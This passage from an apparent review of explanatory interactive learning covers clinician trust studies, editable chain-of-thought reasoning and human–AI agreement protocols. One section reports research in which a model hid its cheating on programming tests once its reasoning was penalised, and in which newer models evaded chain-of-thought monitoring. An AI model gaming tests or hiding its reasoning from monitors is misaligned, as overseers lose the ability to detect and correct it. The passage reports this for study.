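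In XIL, the equivalent of seeing the same board would be seeing a new heatmap for the photograph the expert has just corrected. That heatmap could look right even if the model still relied on the watermark in other photographs. The expert might learn more from seeing cases on which the old and new models disagree, but Solomon and colleagues tested this idea with lay people and a simple game, not with experts and heatmaps.

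The study also measured reliance by having participants choose whether they or the agent would play one final game, with a bonus based on the score. In the group that had seen the biggest differences, people who let the agent play had better agents than those who chose to play themselves, which suggests calibrated trust. The other groups showed no such difference. More people let the agent play in the biggest-differences group than in the other groups, but only the comparison with the random-board group was significant, using a one-sided test.

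### Clinicians who see explanations

Professionals might judge explanations better than lay people, because they know which reasons make sense. But they may also have habits and time pressures that explanations do little to change. Simkute (2024) argues in *Reimagining explainability in expert contexts* that experts often rely too much on AI systems or refuse to use them, and that explanations have rarely solved this in practice.

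*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) reports a study in which 116 clinicians tried to tell melanomas from harmless moles in magnified photographs. They worked first without AI, then with the AI's diagnosis, and finally with the diagnosis and an explanation. The explanation named features that dermatologists already use, such as black dots near the edge of a mole, and outlined where the AI had found them.

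Adding explanations raised the clinicians' stated trust in the AI's decisions by 17.5% and their confidence in their own diagnoses by 12.3%. Their diagnostic accuracy rose from 72.3% to 73.2%, which was not a significant difference.

Chanda and colleagues also measured how often the clinicians' diagnoses matched those of the AI:

| | AI diagnosis only | With explanation | Change in percentage points (95% interval) |
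|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement in all cases | 77.1% | 79.5% | +2.4 (0.65 to 4.2) |
| Agreement when the AI was wrong | 63.0% | 67.9% | +4.8 (−1.2 to 10.9) |

The increase in agreement with wrong diagnoses could easily be due to chance. But the explanations showed no sign of helping clinicians reject the AI's mistakes, which better calibration would require. Agreement is also an imperfect measure of reliance, because a clinician may reach the same diagnosis independently.

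Clinicians' stated trust did not follow the AI's uncertainty either. In the last phase, the system also showed how certain it was, but the average trust rating was 6.95 when it was confident and 6.96 when it was not. Among cases where the clinician and the AI agreed on the diagnosis, trust was slightly higher when the explanation included more of the features the clinician had chosen in the first phase. The correlation was only 0.087, but it raises the possibility that clinicians trusted the AI more because its explanations resembled their own reasoning.

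All the clinicians saw the explanations in the last phase, so some of the rise in trust may have come from seeing the same pictures again or getting used to the system. A comparison group that repeated the task without explanations would have helped to separate these effects from the effect of the explanations.

A later eye-tracking study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, found a benefit that Chanda and colleagues had not. Among 76 dermatologists who diagnosed 16 pictures, explanations increased balanced accuracy by 2.8 percentage points compared with AI advice alone. The dermatologists' eyes also stopped more often on a picture when they disagreed with the AI, which the researchers interpret as greater mental effort. This suggests that they did not simply accept the advice. But the increase in accuracy doesn't by itself show calibrated trust, because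 it could come from accepting more right advice, rejecting more wrong advice, or both.

Evidence from other specialties is also mixed. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, classed only eight studies as having a low risk of bias. In one of them, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions, and to 88.5% when heatmaps were added, but the further gain was not significant. In another, 97 clinicians surveyed rated Grad-CAM heatmaps highly for trust and clarity. The survey measured stated trust but not whether the clinicians would have relied on the model appropriately.

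Some study designs can't detect misplaced trust. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only cases in which the advice was correct, so someone who followed it blindly would have got every case right. The researchers acknowledge that results could differ when a real system makes mistakes.

A stricter test would keep the AI's recommendation but replace its explanation with a bad one. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* did this in ten cases, without telling the clinicians that the explanations were faulty. It combined the accuracy of the clinicians' doses and their confidence into a single score. Reporting the two separately would be more useful, since a bad explanation might lower a clinician's confidence without changing the dose she prescribes.

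### Calibration or bias

Lower trust after correcting mistakes can be a bias or an improvement. Suppose a system is 80% accurate. If people who only watch it estimate 88% and people who correct it estimate 81%, correction has made the estimates more accurate. If they estimate 80% and 73%, correction has made the estimates less accurate, although the gap is still seven points. (All the estimates are invented.) The 2026 paper describes the result of the 2020 experiment as underestimation. But the statistical tests of correction in both papers compare the groups with each other, not with the system's true accuracy, so a significant difference alone doesn't show which group judged the system better.

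In XIL, even a model's true test score can be misleading. The uncorrected sugar beet network scored almost perfectly on the ordinary test images, so an expert who stopped trusting it after seeing its heatmaps highlight the gel would seem far too pessimistic. But the expert would have been right about how the network might perform without the gel. Someone who planned to use the network outside the laboratory should have trusted it more after the correction, even though its score on the ordinary test images had fallen.

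The cases an expert corrects are also a poor guide to the model's overall accuracy if active learning chose them because the model was uncertain about them. A model that is right on 90% of all cases might be right on only 60% of the ones she sees. If she estimates its accuracy at 60%, she will be right about those cases but will trust the model too little on others. Narrative bias has the opposite effect and leads her to trust the model too much.

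To find out which has happened, researchers could test the expert before and after she corrects the model, each time on a separate set of cases from the setting where she would use it, and count how many right and wrong predictions she accepts. The correction has improved her calibration if she gets better at accepting the right ones and rejecting the wrong ones, whether or not she reports more trust. If the model is 95% accurate, a random set of 100 cases will contain only about five mistakes, so researchers would need to use many more cases or deliberately include more of the model's mistakes.

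## When the explanation is a language model's written reasoning

A language model can explain an answer by first writing out its reasoning, called a chain of thought. An expert who disagrees with a step can rewrite it in ordinary words, and the model then regenerates everything after it. She doesn't need software to turn her correction into training data, and she can be imprecise, saying for example that age should count "a bit less". But the edit usually affects only the current answer, because nobody retrains the model, and sometimes that answer stays the same.

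### Editing one step

Suppose a hospital ward has 4 boxes of 25 masks, and staff use 15 masks a day from Monday to Friday. Someone asks a language model how many masks are left. (The problem and the model's steps are invented.)

| Step | First version | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 × 25 = 100 masks | Unchanged |
| 2 | Monday to Friday is 4 days, so staff use 4 × 15 = 60 masks | The person corrects this to 5 days and 5 × 15 = 75 masks |
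| 3 | 100 − 60 = 40 masks are left | The model now writes 100 − 75 = 25 |

A language model produces text piece by piece, and each piece depends on the text before it. The software gives the model the question, the first step and the corrected second step, and the model continues from there.

The correction to the horse network could affect every later photograph because it changed the network's weights, the numbers it had learned in training. Here the weights stay the same, so if a colleague asks a similar question tomorrow, the model may count four days again. If the person had wrongly written "6 days", the model would probably have answered 10, but that mistake too would have affected only one answer.

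Researchers were correcting models' explanations without retraining the models before today's chatbots existed. In *Improving Neural Model Performance through Natural Language Feedback on Their Explanations*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2021) worked with a model that drew cause-and-effect diagrams to help answer questions such as whether bigger waves make rocks more likely to shrink. Many diagrams repeated the same event in several places. Without changing this model, the researchers trained a second one to repair its diagrams in response to written feedback. People found the diagrams hard to check, so the researchers used simple rules to generate the feedback instead. Repetitions fell from 2.11 to 1.25 per diagram. On two sets of questions, using repaired diagrams instead of the originals raised accuracy by only 0.7 and 1.0 percentage points.

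### Four designs and who tested them

In *Interactive Reasoning*, Pang, Li and colleagues (2025) built Hippo, a program that turns a model's chain of thought into a tree of topics. Users can edit, delete or add branches before the model writes its final answer. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tried to make mistakes easier to find by displaying the reasoning as highlighted steps, lines of simplified code, or a diagram.

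In *Deep Interaction* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), users edit the model's reasoning directly, as they would in a word processor. In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) had the model write self-contained steps, each with a goal, assumptions and a result, so that users could comment on a faulty step.

| Study | Who took part | Task | Could they change the reasoning? |
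|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues | 16 chatbot users | Everyday dilemmas with no right answer | Yes |
| Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues | 125 undergraduates | School maths with planted mistakes | No |
| Zhou, Zhang and colleagues | Mostly a simulated user, with students for comparison | Science questions, from university entrance level upwards | Yes |
| Schröppel | 80 online participants | School maths with the model's own mistakes | Yes, by commenting on a step |

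None of these tests had specialists correct a model in their own field. Both studies of school maths used GSM8K, a collection of word problems, most of which language models could already solve. The model in Schröppel's experiment solved about 95% of the test problems without help, so he had to pick some of its failures to give participants something to correct.

### What people did with editable reasoning

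In the Hippo study, each participant worked on one dilemma with the editable tree and another with editable plain text. One dilemma was whether to step in when ageing parents can no longer manage their money. Participants rated their control over the reasoning at 5.75 out of 7 with Hippo and 4.19 with plain text (p = 0.003), and their awareness of its assumptions at 6.25 and 4.69 (p = 0.012). Their satisfaction with the final answer did not differ significantly. The dilemmas had no right answers, so these ratings can't show whether anyone made a better decision.

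People seldom changed the reasoning unless Hippo stopped and asked them a question. With the plain text, only four of the 16 participants typed in anything from their own experience. One said that the text made sense, so there was no reason to change it. This reluctance is a problem for any method that relies on people to volunteer corrections. Another participant took Hippo's repeated questions as a sign that the model was not very good.

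After the study, a computational neuroscientist used Hippo to research how the brain moves memories from one region to another, which was the closest any of the four studies came to expert use. She stopped the tree as it grew and added follow-up questions, such as whether a certain brain signal carries memory information. Halfway through, she had most of the answer and wanted to skip to the end. The session shows that a specialist can find editable reasoning useful for exploring a subject, but it did not test whether she could find and fix a mistake.

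### How well the model follows an edit

*Deep Interaction* addresses a common complaint about chatbots, that they repeat a mistake after acknowledging the user's correction. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues found that editing the reasoning directly can fail in the same way if the new text is too similar to the old. Their software therefore shortens the reasoning before the edit and hides the numbers in it, puts the edited passage in bold, and removes most of what came after. Another language model rewrites the result as a short guide, and the original model starts again from the question and this guide.

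They tested this on 20,000 difficult questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. The model solved 54.2% of them at first. After one round of correction, it solved 65.2% with ordinary chat and 74.9% with editing. After four rounds, the figures were 80.4% and 86.7%. When the researchers compared editing with Interactive Reasoning, however, the two scored almost the same, with 95.6% for editing and 95.7% for Interactive Reasoning after the fourth round, and 96.8% and 96.1% after the fifth.

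The corrections in the large test came from software that had the reference solutions, so the test measured how well the model responds to good corrections, not how often a person would notice the mistake. Even so, only 72% of the attempted corrections in mathematics and 63% in biology fixed the step they targeted.

To check the simulation, the researchers gave 200 hard problems to students from highly ranked universities. Within four rounds, the students led the model to the right answer on 172 of them, compared with 150 for the simulation. This suggests the simulation doesn't exaggerate what capable users can achieve. But the researchers warn that the model may follow a wrong correction and write a convincing justification for it. They expect the method to suit people who understand the task well better than the general public.

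Schröppel's experiment came closer to the full loop, because people had to notice the model's own mistakes before they could correct them. Each participant saw two right and two wrong solutions. If they judged a solution wrong, they commented on it, and the model wrote a new version. About half saw the structured steps, and the rest saw an ordinary chain of thought.

| | Structured steps | Ordinary chain of thought |
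|---|---|---|
| Ease of use (out of 7) | 6.09 | 5.69 |
| Usefulness (out of 7) | 5.83 | 5.43 |
| Solutions judged correctly | 62% | 68% |
| Wrong answers put right through feedback | 36% | 60% |

The ratings significantly favoured the structured steps, but performance was better with the other format, though not significantly. Someone who checked only the ratings would have concluded that the new format worked. The last row covers only people who recognised at least one wrong solution: 13 of the 37 who saw structured steps and 24 of the other 43. Schröppel suggests that the structured reasoning may have lost its benefit because it was about three times as long.

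### Finding the mistake

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues presented the same reasoning in different formats. Each student checked ten solutions in one format and had to name the faulty step in any solution they judged wrong.

| Format | Solutions judged correctly | Faulty step identified |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% |
| Highlighted steps | 80.6% | 79.3% |
| Lines of code | 82.5% | 80.1% |
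| Diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% |

Students did significantly better on both measures with each of the three interactive formats than with plain text. But nine of every ten solutions were wrong, so a student who always answered "wrong" would have judged 90% correctly, a higher score than students achieved with any format. A format could also have raised the first score just by making students more suspicious. The second score is better evidence, because suspicion alone wouldn't help students identify the faulty step.

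The paper also gives exactly the same overall test result for judging solutions, finding the faulty step and time taken. Three different measures are very unlikely to produce identical results, so the statistics need checking. The main finding doesn't depend on this figure, because the comparisons between pairs of formats have separate results.

A diagram may therefore help people find a mistake once they have reason to look for one. The experiment did not test a model that is right 95% of the time, whose users would have to keep checking many correct solutions. The students could also have done the sums themselves, whereas a specialist checking a long medical argument often can't work out the answer so easily and depends more on the written reasoning.

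### False trust

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested people who had to rely on the explanation. They gave high-school graduates problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Participants knew enough science to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each saw four right and four wrong answers from DeepSeek R1, whose full chain of thought is visible.

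There were five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the answer, and each of the other four also saw either the full chain of thought, a summary of it, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it.

| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |
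| Summary of the chain of thought | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Full chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% |

People accepted wrong answers most often after reading an argument for the answer, and least often after reading both sides. The summary also slightly reduced acceptance of wrong answers. According to the paper's abstract, chains of thought make people accept more answers whether or not they are right, but the table doesn't support this for wrong ones. With the full chain of thought, people accepted many more right answers, but they accepted 54.0% of wrong answers, compared with 54.2% without it.

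Each percentage rests on about 100 judgements, so it has a margin of error of roughly ten points. The advantage of seeing both sides could be due to chance. Participants also knew less about the problems than a specialist knows about her own field.

Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. False trust was highest among people who saw no explanation, at 47.3%, and lowest among people who saw arguments for both sides, at 40.9%. These figures contradict the paper's statement that chains of thought and one-sided arguments increased false trust compared with no explanation.

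Before each answer, participants also said how well they knew the problem. The next table shows how often they judged the model's answer correctly.

| What participants saw | Knew the answer | Might solve it with time | Could not solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 80.0% | 47.4% | 46.7% |
| Argument for the answer | 76.9% | 61.0% | 51.2% |
| Arguments for and against | 61.5% | 64.0% | 56.7% |
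| Summary of the chain of thought | 79.2% | 51.8% | 57.0% |
| Full chain of thought | 63.6% | 61.7% | 58.9% |

People who knew the answer did best without any explanation. Those who might have solved the problem did best with arguments on both sides, and those who couldn't solve it did best with the full chain of thought. An expert would often resemble the first group, for whom arguments on both sides were the least helpful option. But this group was small (its 61.5% could be as few as 8 of 13 judgements), so its results are the least certain.

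Participants also rated whether the explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They said yes in 83.0% of cases for the argument in favour, but in only 56.5% for the full chain of thought. A different model had written the arguments afterwards, independently of R1's reasoning. The explanation they rated highest was therefore plausible but not faithful, since it could not have shown how R1 reached its answer.

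### When the written reasoning did not produce the answer

A model may reach its answer partly by a route that its chain of thought doesn't show, even though the chain of thought comes before the answer and so looks more faithful than an argument written afterwards. Suppose the model in the mask problem had taken the number 40 from a similar problem in its training data and written steps that led to it. The person could correct the number of days and still get 40. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues saw signs of this in their tests, where models sometimes gave the right answer after wrong steps, or repeated an old answer after the numbers in the question had changed.

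Editing a step in the written reasoning is a small test of whether the answer depended on it. If changing four days to five has no effect on the answer, that step probably did not matter. A changed answer is harder to interpret, because the model may follow the person's new text as it would any other instruction, even if the old text had little to do with its first answer. A successful edit therefore shows that the model can use the corrected step, but not that the original step caused the mistake.

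The companies that build these models have also found that written reasoning can be incomplete. Palod and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2025 paper *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* as evidence that models' answers do not always follow from their written reasoning. They also cite experiments in which models reached correct answers through intermediate text that made no sense to a reader. In those experiments, the correctness of the text was only loosely related to the correctness of the answer.

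Training a model on corrections to its reasoning could make the problem worse. The Decoder's *Suppressing AI's bad thoughts just teaches it to scheme in private* describes a 2025 study in which OpenAI used one language model to read another's chain of thought during training. The model being trained sometimes cheated on programming tasks, for example by making a function always return "true" so that it passed the tests, and it often wrote the plan in its reasoning. When the researchers penalised such statements, the model stopped writing them but continued to cheat. Dembinsky and colleagues saw a similar gap between heatmaps and behaviour in image networks.

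OpenAI's documents for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, suggest that written reasoning is becoming less informative. OpenAI uses "monitorability" to mean how far a model's chain of thought reveals its misbehaviour. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*, the model's safety report describes a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the report, quotes a passage stating that OpenAI's standard tests showed the decrease.

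OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* adds that the evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which researchers told the model to avoid detection. The company had not seen reasoning hidden inside ordinary text, and it found Astra less likely overall to break security and safety restrictions than the previous model. Bensinger (2026), in *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*, reports that Astra could not yet consistently disguise its reasoning on more complicated problems. thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI as saying that a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, evades monitoring better in some tests.

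This may be partly because newer models need to write less. Inc. Russia describes an OpenAI study which found that models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra increasingly solve hard problems without detailed written steps. The study attributes the loss of transparency partly to the models' design and training and to efforts to save computing costs. It also found that models with more control over their written reasoning were not always better at evading monitoring, so such control is only an indirect sign of risk. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) says that several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking its reported design further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning.

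These tests looked for misbehaviour, not for the ordinary mistakes a doctor or engineer would want to correct. But a model that writes fewer of its steps also gives an expert fewer steps to edit. Palod and colleagues point out that many companies already show users what appears to be a summary instead of the full chain of thought. An expert who edits a summary is correcting text that the model did not use to reach its answer.

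She can still test the model by changing the question. If she replaces "Monday to Friday" with "Monday to Thursday", the number of masks left should rise by 15. A model that gives the same answer both times has not taken the days into account properly, even if its written reasoning mentions them.

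## What repeated exchange guarantees in theory

Researchers have also studied the correction loop mathematically, by setting rules for what each side may send and how it must reply, then proving what follows over many rounds. In the PXP protocol, a person and a machine exchange predictions and explanations. In agreement protocols, they exchange only predictions or recommended actions. In discriminative feature feedback, a teacher responds to the machine's mistakes by naming a difference between two cases. The proofs apply only if participants follow the rules, which experts may find hard.

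### The PXP protocol

In a repeated exchange, the model must be able to use the expert's reply as well as give a good explanation. *One-way Explainability Isn't The Message* (Srinivasan, Bain and Coiera, 2022) therefore argues for "two-way intelligibility", judged by what the recipient does with the information. In one example, a model that has to tell two kinds of points apart does no better than guessing until a geographer supplies a map on which all the points of one kind are port cities. The model then gets every point right, so the map counts as intelligible to it. Likewise, a model's explanation counts as intelligible to a person if she refutes it.

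Baskar, Srinivasan and colleagues (2023), in *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain*, built a protocol, PXP, on this idea. The two sides take turns to send messages about one case. Each message contains a prediction, an explanation and a tag. To choose the tag, the sender compares its own prediction and explanation with the ones it has just received:

| | Explanations agree | Explanations disagree |
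|---|---|---|
| **Predictions match** | Ratify | Revise if the sender changes its own view, otherwise refute |
| **Predictions differ** | Revise if the sender changes its own view, otherwise refute | Reject |

Here is a short session about an X-ray, with an invented model and radiologist:

| Sender | Prediction | Explanation | Tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Pneumonia | Portable scanner | (opens the session) |
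| Radiologist | Pneumonia | Lung shadow | Refute |
| Model | Pneumonia | Lung shadow | Revise |
| Radiologist | Pneumonia | Lung shadow | Ratify |

A session is one-way intelligible for a participant if that participant sends at least one "ratify" or "revise" tag and no "reject" tags. It is two-way intelligible if this holds for both participants. The radiologist sent "refute" and "ratify", and the model sent "revise", so this session is two-way intelligible.

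A participant who only refutes does not meet the definition. Baskar and colleagues explain that no one can tell from the tag alone whether someone understood an explanation and disagreed, or couldn't follow it. This is reasonable, but it conflicts with the earlier rule that refuting an explanation is a sign of having understood it. The conflict appears in their case study, in which a radiologist had assessed a model's predictions and explanations for 30 X-rays of possible Covid patients. The researchers assigned the tags afterwards and counted 17 ratifications, 11 refutations and 2 rejections. In one refutation, the radiologist pointed out that the explanation had left out a cloudy area in the upper right lung. The radiologist had plainly understood the explanation, but only the 17 ratified cases meet the definition.

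Baskar and colleagues prove that a session must end if the protocol limits how often the two sides can repeat the same kind of exchange. The two sides can still agree on a wrong answer. If the lung shadow in the example were harmless and the radiologist mistaken, the tags would be the same. The researchers can guarantee a true answer only if one side has already learned it from an infallible source and sticks to it. They also assume, rather than prove, that a participant improves its judgement when it revises its view to match the other's.

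PXP does not specify how to decide whether two explanations agree. A program can compare two logical rules, but comparing two paragraphs is harder, and the proofs require both sides to apply the same standard. The proofs also ignore the effort of sending messages, which matters when one side is a busy doctor.

### Trials with a language model

Mestha, Sathyanarayana and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Turn Human–LLM Interaction Through the Lens of a Two-Way Intelligibility Protocol*, tried PXP with the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude diagnosed X-rays and proposed ways to synthesise drug molecules, in sessions of up to ten messages. For the X-rays, a database of experts' diagnoses and reports stood in for the human, and a second language model judged whether two explanations agreed. Two chemists with different levels of training took part in separate drug trials. The paper is unclear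 about whether the human side of another drug trial was a database or a chemist on the research team.

Each column in the table covers 20 sessions, and the X-ray figures are medians of five runs.

| Sessions in which | X-rays, database | Drugs, database or chemist | Drugs, less trained chemist | Drugs, more trained chemist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides met the definition | 19 | 18 | 19 | 17 |
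| The human side ratified at once | 4 | 8 | 12 | 7 |
| The model revised and never refuted or rejected | 15 | 10 | 8 | 11 |
| The human side revised and never refuted or rejected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The high figures in the first row are less impressive than they look, because one early rejection would have disqualified a session and the software didn't allow "reject" until a session had reached a minimum length. Until then, someone who disagreed with everything had to send "refute" or "revise" instead.

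Nearly all the recorded changes came from the model. The database could not revise its answers, so its figure had to be zero. The chemists could revise theirs, but the last row leaves out any chemist who first refuted the model and later agreed with it. The zeros therefore don't prove that the chemists never changed their minds.

In the database trials, the model could revise an answer only if the revision improved its accuracy on a separate set of cases, and its performance rose as sessions grew longer. The trials with the two chemists had no such check, and Mestha and colleagues found that the model could then treat a chemist's reply as intelligible without performing any better.

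### From Aumann's theorem to calibrated conversations

Agreement protocols come from a theorem that Robert Aumann published in 1976. Suppose two people start with the same correct probabilities, see different evidence, and update perfectly. If each knows the other's resulting probability, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end, their probabilities must be equal. Later researchers showed that such people can reach this agreement by taking turns sharing their current estimates. In 2005, Scott Aaronson proved a limit on how many messages they need to come close to agreement.

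No doctor or neural network reasons perfectly, so *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) replaces perfect reasoning with a weaker condition. For each case, the model predicts a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability of a disease. The doctor replies with her own number, and they keep exchanging predictions until the two numbers are close. Both then learn the true outcome before the next case.

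The condition is conversation calibration. A forecaster is calibrated in the ordinary sense if, for example, 70% of the patients to whom she gives a 70% chance have the disease. Conversation calibration requires this to hold for each value of the other side's last prediction as well. If the doctor has just said 40% and the model replies with 70%, then 70% of the patients with that pair of numbers must have the disease. For every round in which the model speaks, and for every pair of values v and v′:

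Σₜ 1[mₜ = v] × 1[hₜ = v′] × (mₜ − yₜ) = 0

Here mₜ is the model's prediction for case t in that round, hₜ is the doctor's prediction in the round before, and yₜ is the outcome (1 for disease, 0 for none). Each bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise, so the sum covers only cases with that pair of predictions. The doctor must meet the same condition in her rounds.

Collina and colleagues give a method that turns any model into one that approximately meets the condition, whoever it interacts with. The theory still assumes that the doctor meets the condition too.

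If both sides meet the condition over enough cases, their numbers come within ε of each other in all but a fraction δ of cases after at most 1/(ε²δ) rounds. With ε = δ = 0.1, they differ by at most ten percentage points in at least 90% of cases after at most 1,000 rounds.

The two sides can also exchange recommended actions, such as "order a scan", instead of numbers. They agree when, by each side's estimate, the other's action is at most ε less useful than its own, on a scale from 0 to 1. A similar calibration condition gives a limit of 1/(εδ) rounds, or 100 in the same example.

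### Why the error falls

Suppose the doctor says 40% for 100 patients, the model replies with 70% for all of them, and 70 turn out to have the disease. The squared error of a prediction is the square of its distance from the outcome:

- The doctor's total is 70 × 0.6² + 30 × 0.4² = 30.
- The model's total is 70 × 0.3² + 30 × 0.7² = 21.

The difference is 9, which is 100 × (0.7 − 0.4)². The same calculation works for any pair of numbers, because calibration guarantees that the latest speaker's number equals the true average for those patients. So whenever the latest speaker is calibrated and disagrees by more than ε, the average error on those cases falls by at least ε².

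In any round where more than a share δ of cases is still in dispute, the average error over all cases falls by at least ε²δ, which is 0.001 in the example. The average error starts at no more than 1 and cannot fall below 0, so the example can have at most 1,000 such rounds.

The limit is a worst case because it assumes the largest possible error at the start and the smallest possible improvement in every round. Always answering 50% to a yes-or-no question gives an average error of only 0.25, which leaves room for 250 rounds of the smallest improvement. If the two sides still differ by 0.3 in half of the cases, the error falls by 0.045 in one round, so at most five such rounds are possible. For actions, each round raises the usefulness of the choice instead of lowering the error. The limit is lower because this gain is proportional to ε rather than ε².

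The amount of data is a bigger problem than the number of rounds. In the formal version of the theorem, the limit for predictions doubles to 2,000 rounds, and the number of cases sufficient for the proof grows as 1/(ε⁶δ³). With ε = δ = 0.1, this is a billion cases before any constant factor. A real pair might need far fewer, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

Under the theorem, the final predictions are more accurate than either side's first one. This does not establish synergy, because the doctor gives her first prediction after seeing the model's, and her accuracy alone is not part of the comparison. If she repeats a calibrated model's number, she meets the condition and they agree at once, but the pair is no better than the model. If she would have done better alone, the exchange has made her predictions worse, and the anchoring that Ghai and colleagues found suggests that this can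 happen.

Neither side sends an explanation. A model that relies on the use of a portable scanner and a doctor who relies on a lung shadow could both estimate 80% and stop. The protocol would record an agreement without revealing that their reasons differed.

### Agreeing too early

Two people can agree and still miss what they could have worked out together. Suppose a lamp is on only when exactly one of its two switches is up. Each person sees a different switch, and each switch is equally likely to be up or down. Both say there is a 50% chance that the lamp is on. They are calibrated and agree at once, but if they had told each other the positions of their switches, they would have known whether the lamp was on.

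Collina, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Prediction*, identified a condition that rules out such cases. The condition covers a set of prediction methods that use both sides' information. Whenever one of these methods can beat a constant guess, at least one side must also be able to beat that guess slightly using only its own information. The lamp example fails this condition because neither switch is informative on its own. If the condition holds and both sides meet a stricter version of conversation calibration, the final predictions are at least as accurate as those of the best method in the set.

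The paper proves that when two perfect Bayesian reasoners agree, the answer they agree on is at least as accurate as the best linear function (a weighted sum of clues) of everything the two know. This guarantee needs no assumption about how the clues relate to the answer, but it can mean little. In the lamp example, the best linear function of the two switches also gives 50%.

Exchanging actions can lose even more information, although the limit on rounds is lower. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three clues a, b and c, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. Alice knows a and c, and Bob knows b. The probability that the right answer is "yes" is 0.5 + 0.20a + 0.15ab + 0.10abc. The table shows the case where a = 1, b = −1 and c = 1.

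| Speaker | Sending probabilities | Sending only an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.70 | Yes |
| Bob | 0.55 | Yes |
| Alice | 0.45, so "no" | Yes |

When Bob says 0.55, Alice can work out that b is −1, combine this with c, and change her answer. When he says only "yes", she learns nothing, because he would have said "yes" for either value of b. Across all combinations of the clues, the answer they agree on differs from the best one a quarter of the time.

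Shi and colleagues also ran tests with four language models, though not with people. Two agents each saw half of a small maze and had to find a way through it together. Three of the four models did no better with written probabilities than with proposed moves alone. The researchers then used mazes with known solutions to train software to correct the probabilities. After four rounds, the correction at least doubled every model's average success rate.

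Some of that improvement came from the exit's position at the bottom right, which made down or right the correct move 97% of the time. For GPT-5.4-nano, one of the smaller models, a rule that discarded every recommendation to go up or left worked about as well as the trained correction. For the larger GPT-5, the trained correction did slightly better than the rule after several rounds.

Passing on the full written response, including any reasoning, worked worst. Both models tested this way solved almost no mazes, although GPT-5.4-nano solved more than 85% when it could see the whole maze. Longer explanations don't necessarily help the recipient. However, a doctor reading a model's reasons for a diagnosis could respond differently from a small language model reading about a maze.

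### Feedback that names a difference

In discriminative feature feedback, which Dasgupta and colleagues introduced in 2018, the model explains its answer by pointing to an earlier case. For example, it might label a new photograph "zebra" and show an earlier photograph of a zebra. If the label is wrong, the teacher gives the right one and names a feature that distinguishes the two photographs. She might say that the new animal is a horse and, unlike the zebra, has no stripes.

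The main results limit how many wrong labels the model can give. Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato (2025), in *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes*, imagine an opponent who picks the cases and the feedback so that the model is wrong every time. The opponent must stay consistent with at least one teacher from an agreed set. The longest run of mistakes the opponent can force is called the DFF dimension, and no deterministic method can guarantee fewer mistakes. The best method reaches this limit by always choosing the answer that would rule out the most if it were wrong.

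In one version, the model has to learn R groups of cases, each defined by at most M features that all its members share. All other cases have a default label. The model then makes at most R × M mistakes. For five diseases with four signs each, the limit is 20 mistakes, however many features the records contain. Roughly, this is because the expert names a sign that matters in each correction, and there are only 20 to learn.

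Feedback on features can be far more informative than labels. Bar Oz and colleagues constructed a problem in which a model given such feedback makes at most one mistake, while a model that learns only from labels can make any number.

These results assume that the teacher never gives a wrong label or names a feature that doesn't separate the groups. In *Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback* (2020), Dasgupta and Sabato allowed for such exceptions and still found limits on the learner's mistakes that did not depend on the number of features. *Improved Robust Algorithms for Learning with Discriminative Feature Feedback* (2022) reports that when an opponent could choose the cases, the earlier limit grew with the square of the number of exceptions, so twice as many exceptions could mean about four times as many mistakes from that source. The later paper gives better limits, though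 in that setting it does so by slightly restricting the feedback a teacher can give.

For teachers in general, Bar Oz and colleagues proved that a low DFF dimension doesn't ensure that a model can learn reliably despite exceptions. In some problems, the model's rate of mistakes eventually falls to the teacher's rate of exceptions. In others, no method can guarantee this, even though a perfect teacher would need to correct only a limited number of mistakes. Researchers don't yet know which problems allow this guarantee when the teacher is imperfect.

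The protocol also has a gap that matters for XIL, because the teacher says nothing when the label is right. If the model labels a watermarked photograph "horse" and gives another watermarked photograph of a horse as its reason, she cannot object. She can correct the model's reliance on the watermark only after it causes a wrong label, such as "horse" for a watermarked photograph of a car.

### Whether experts meet the assumptions

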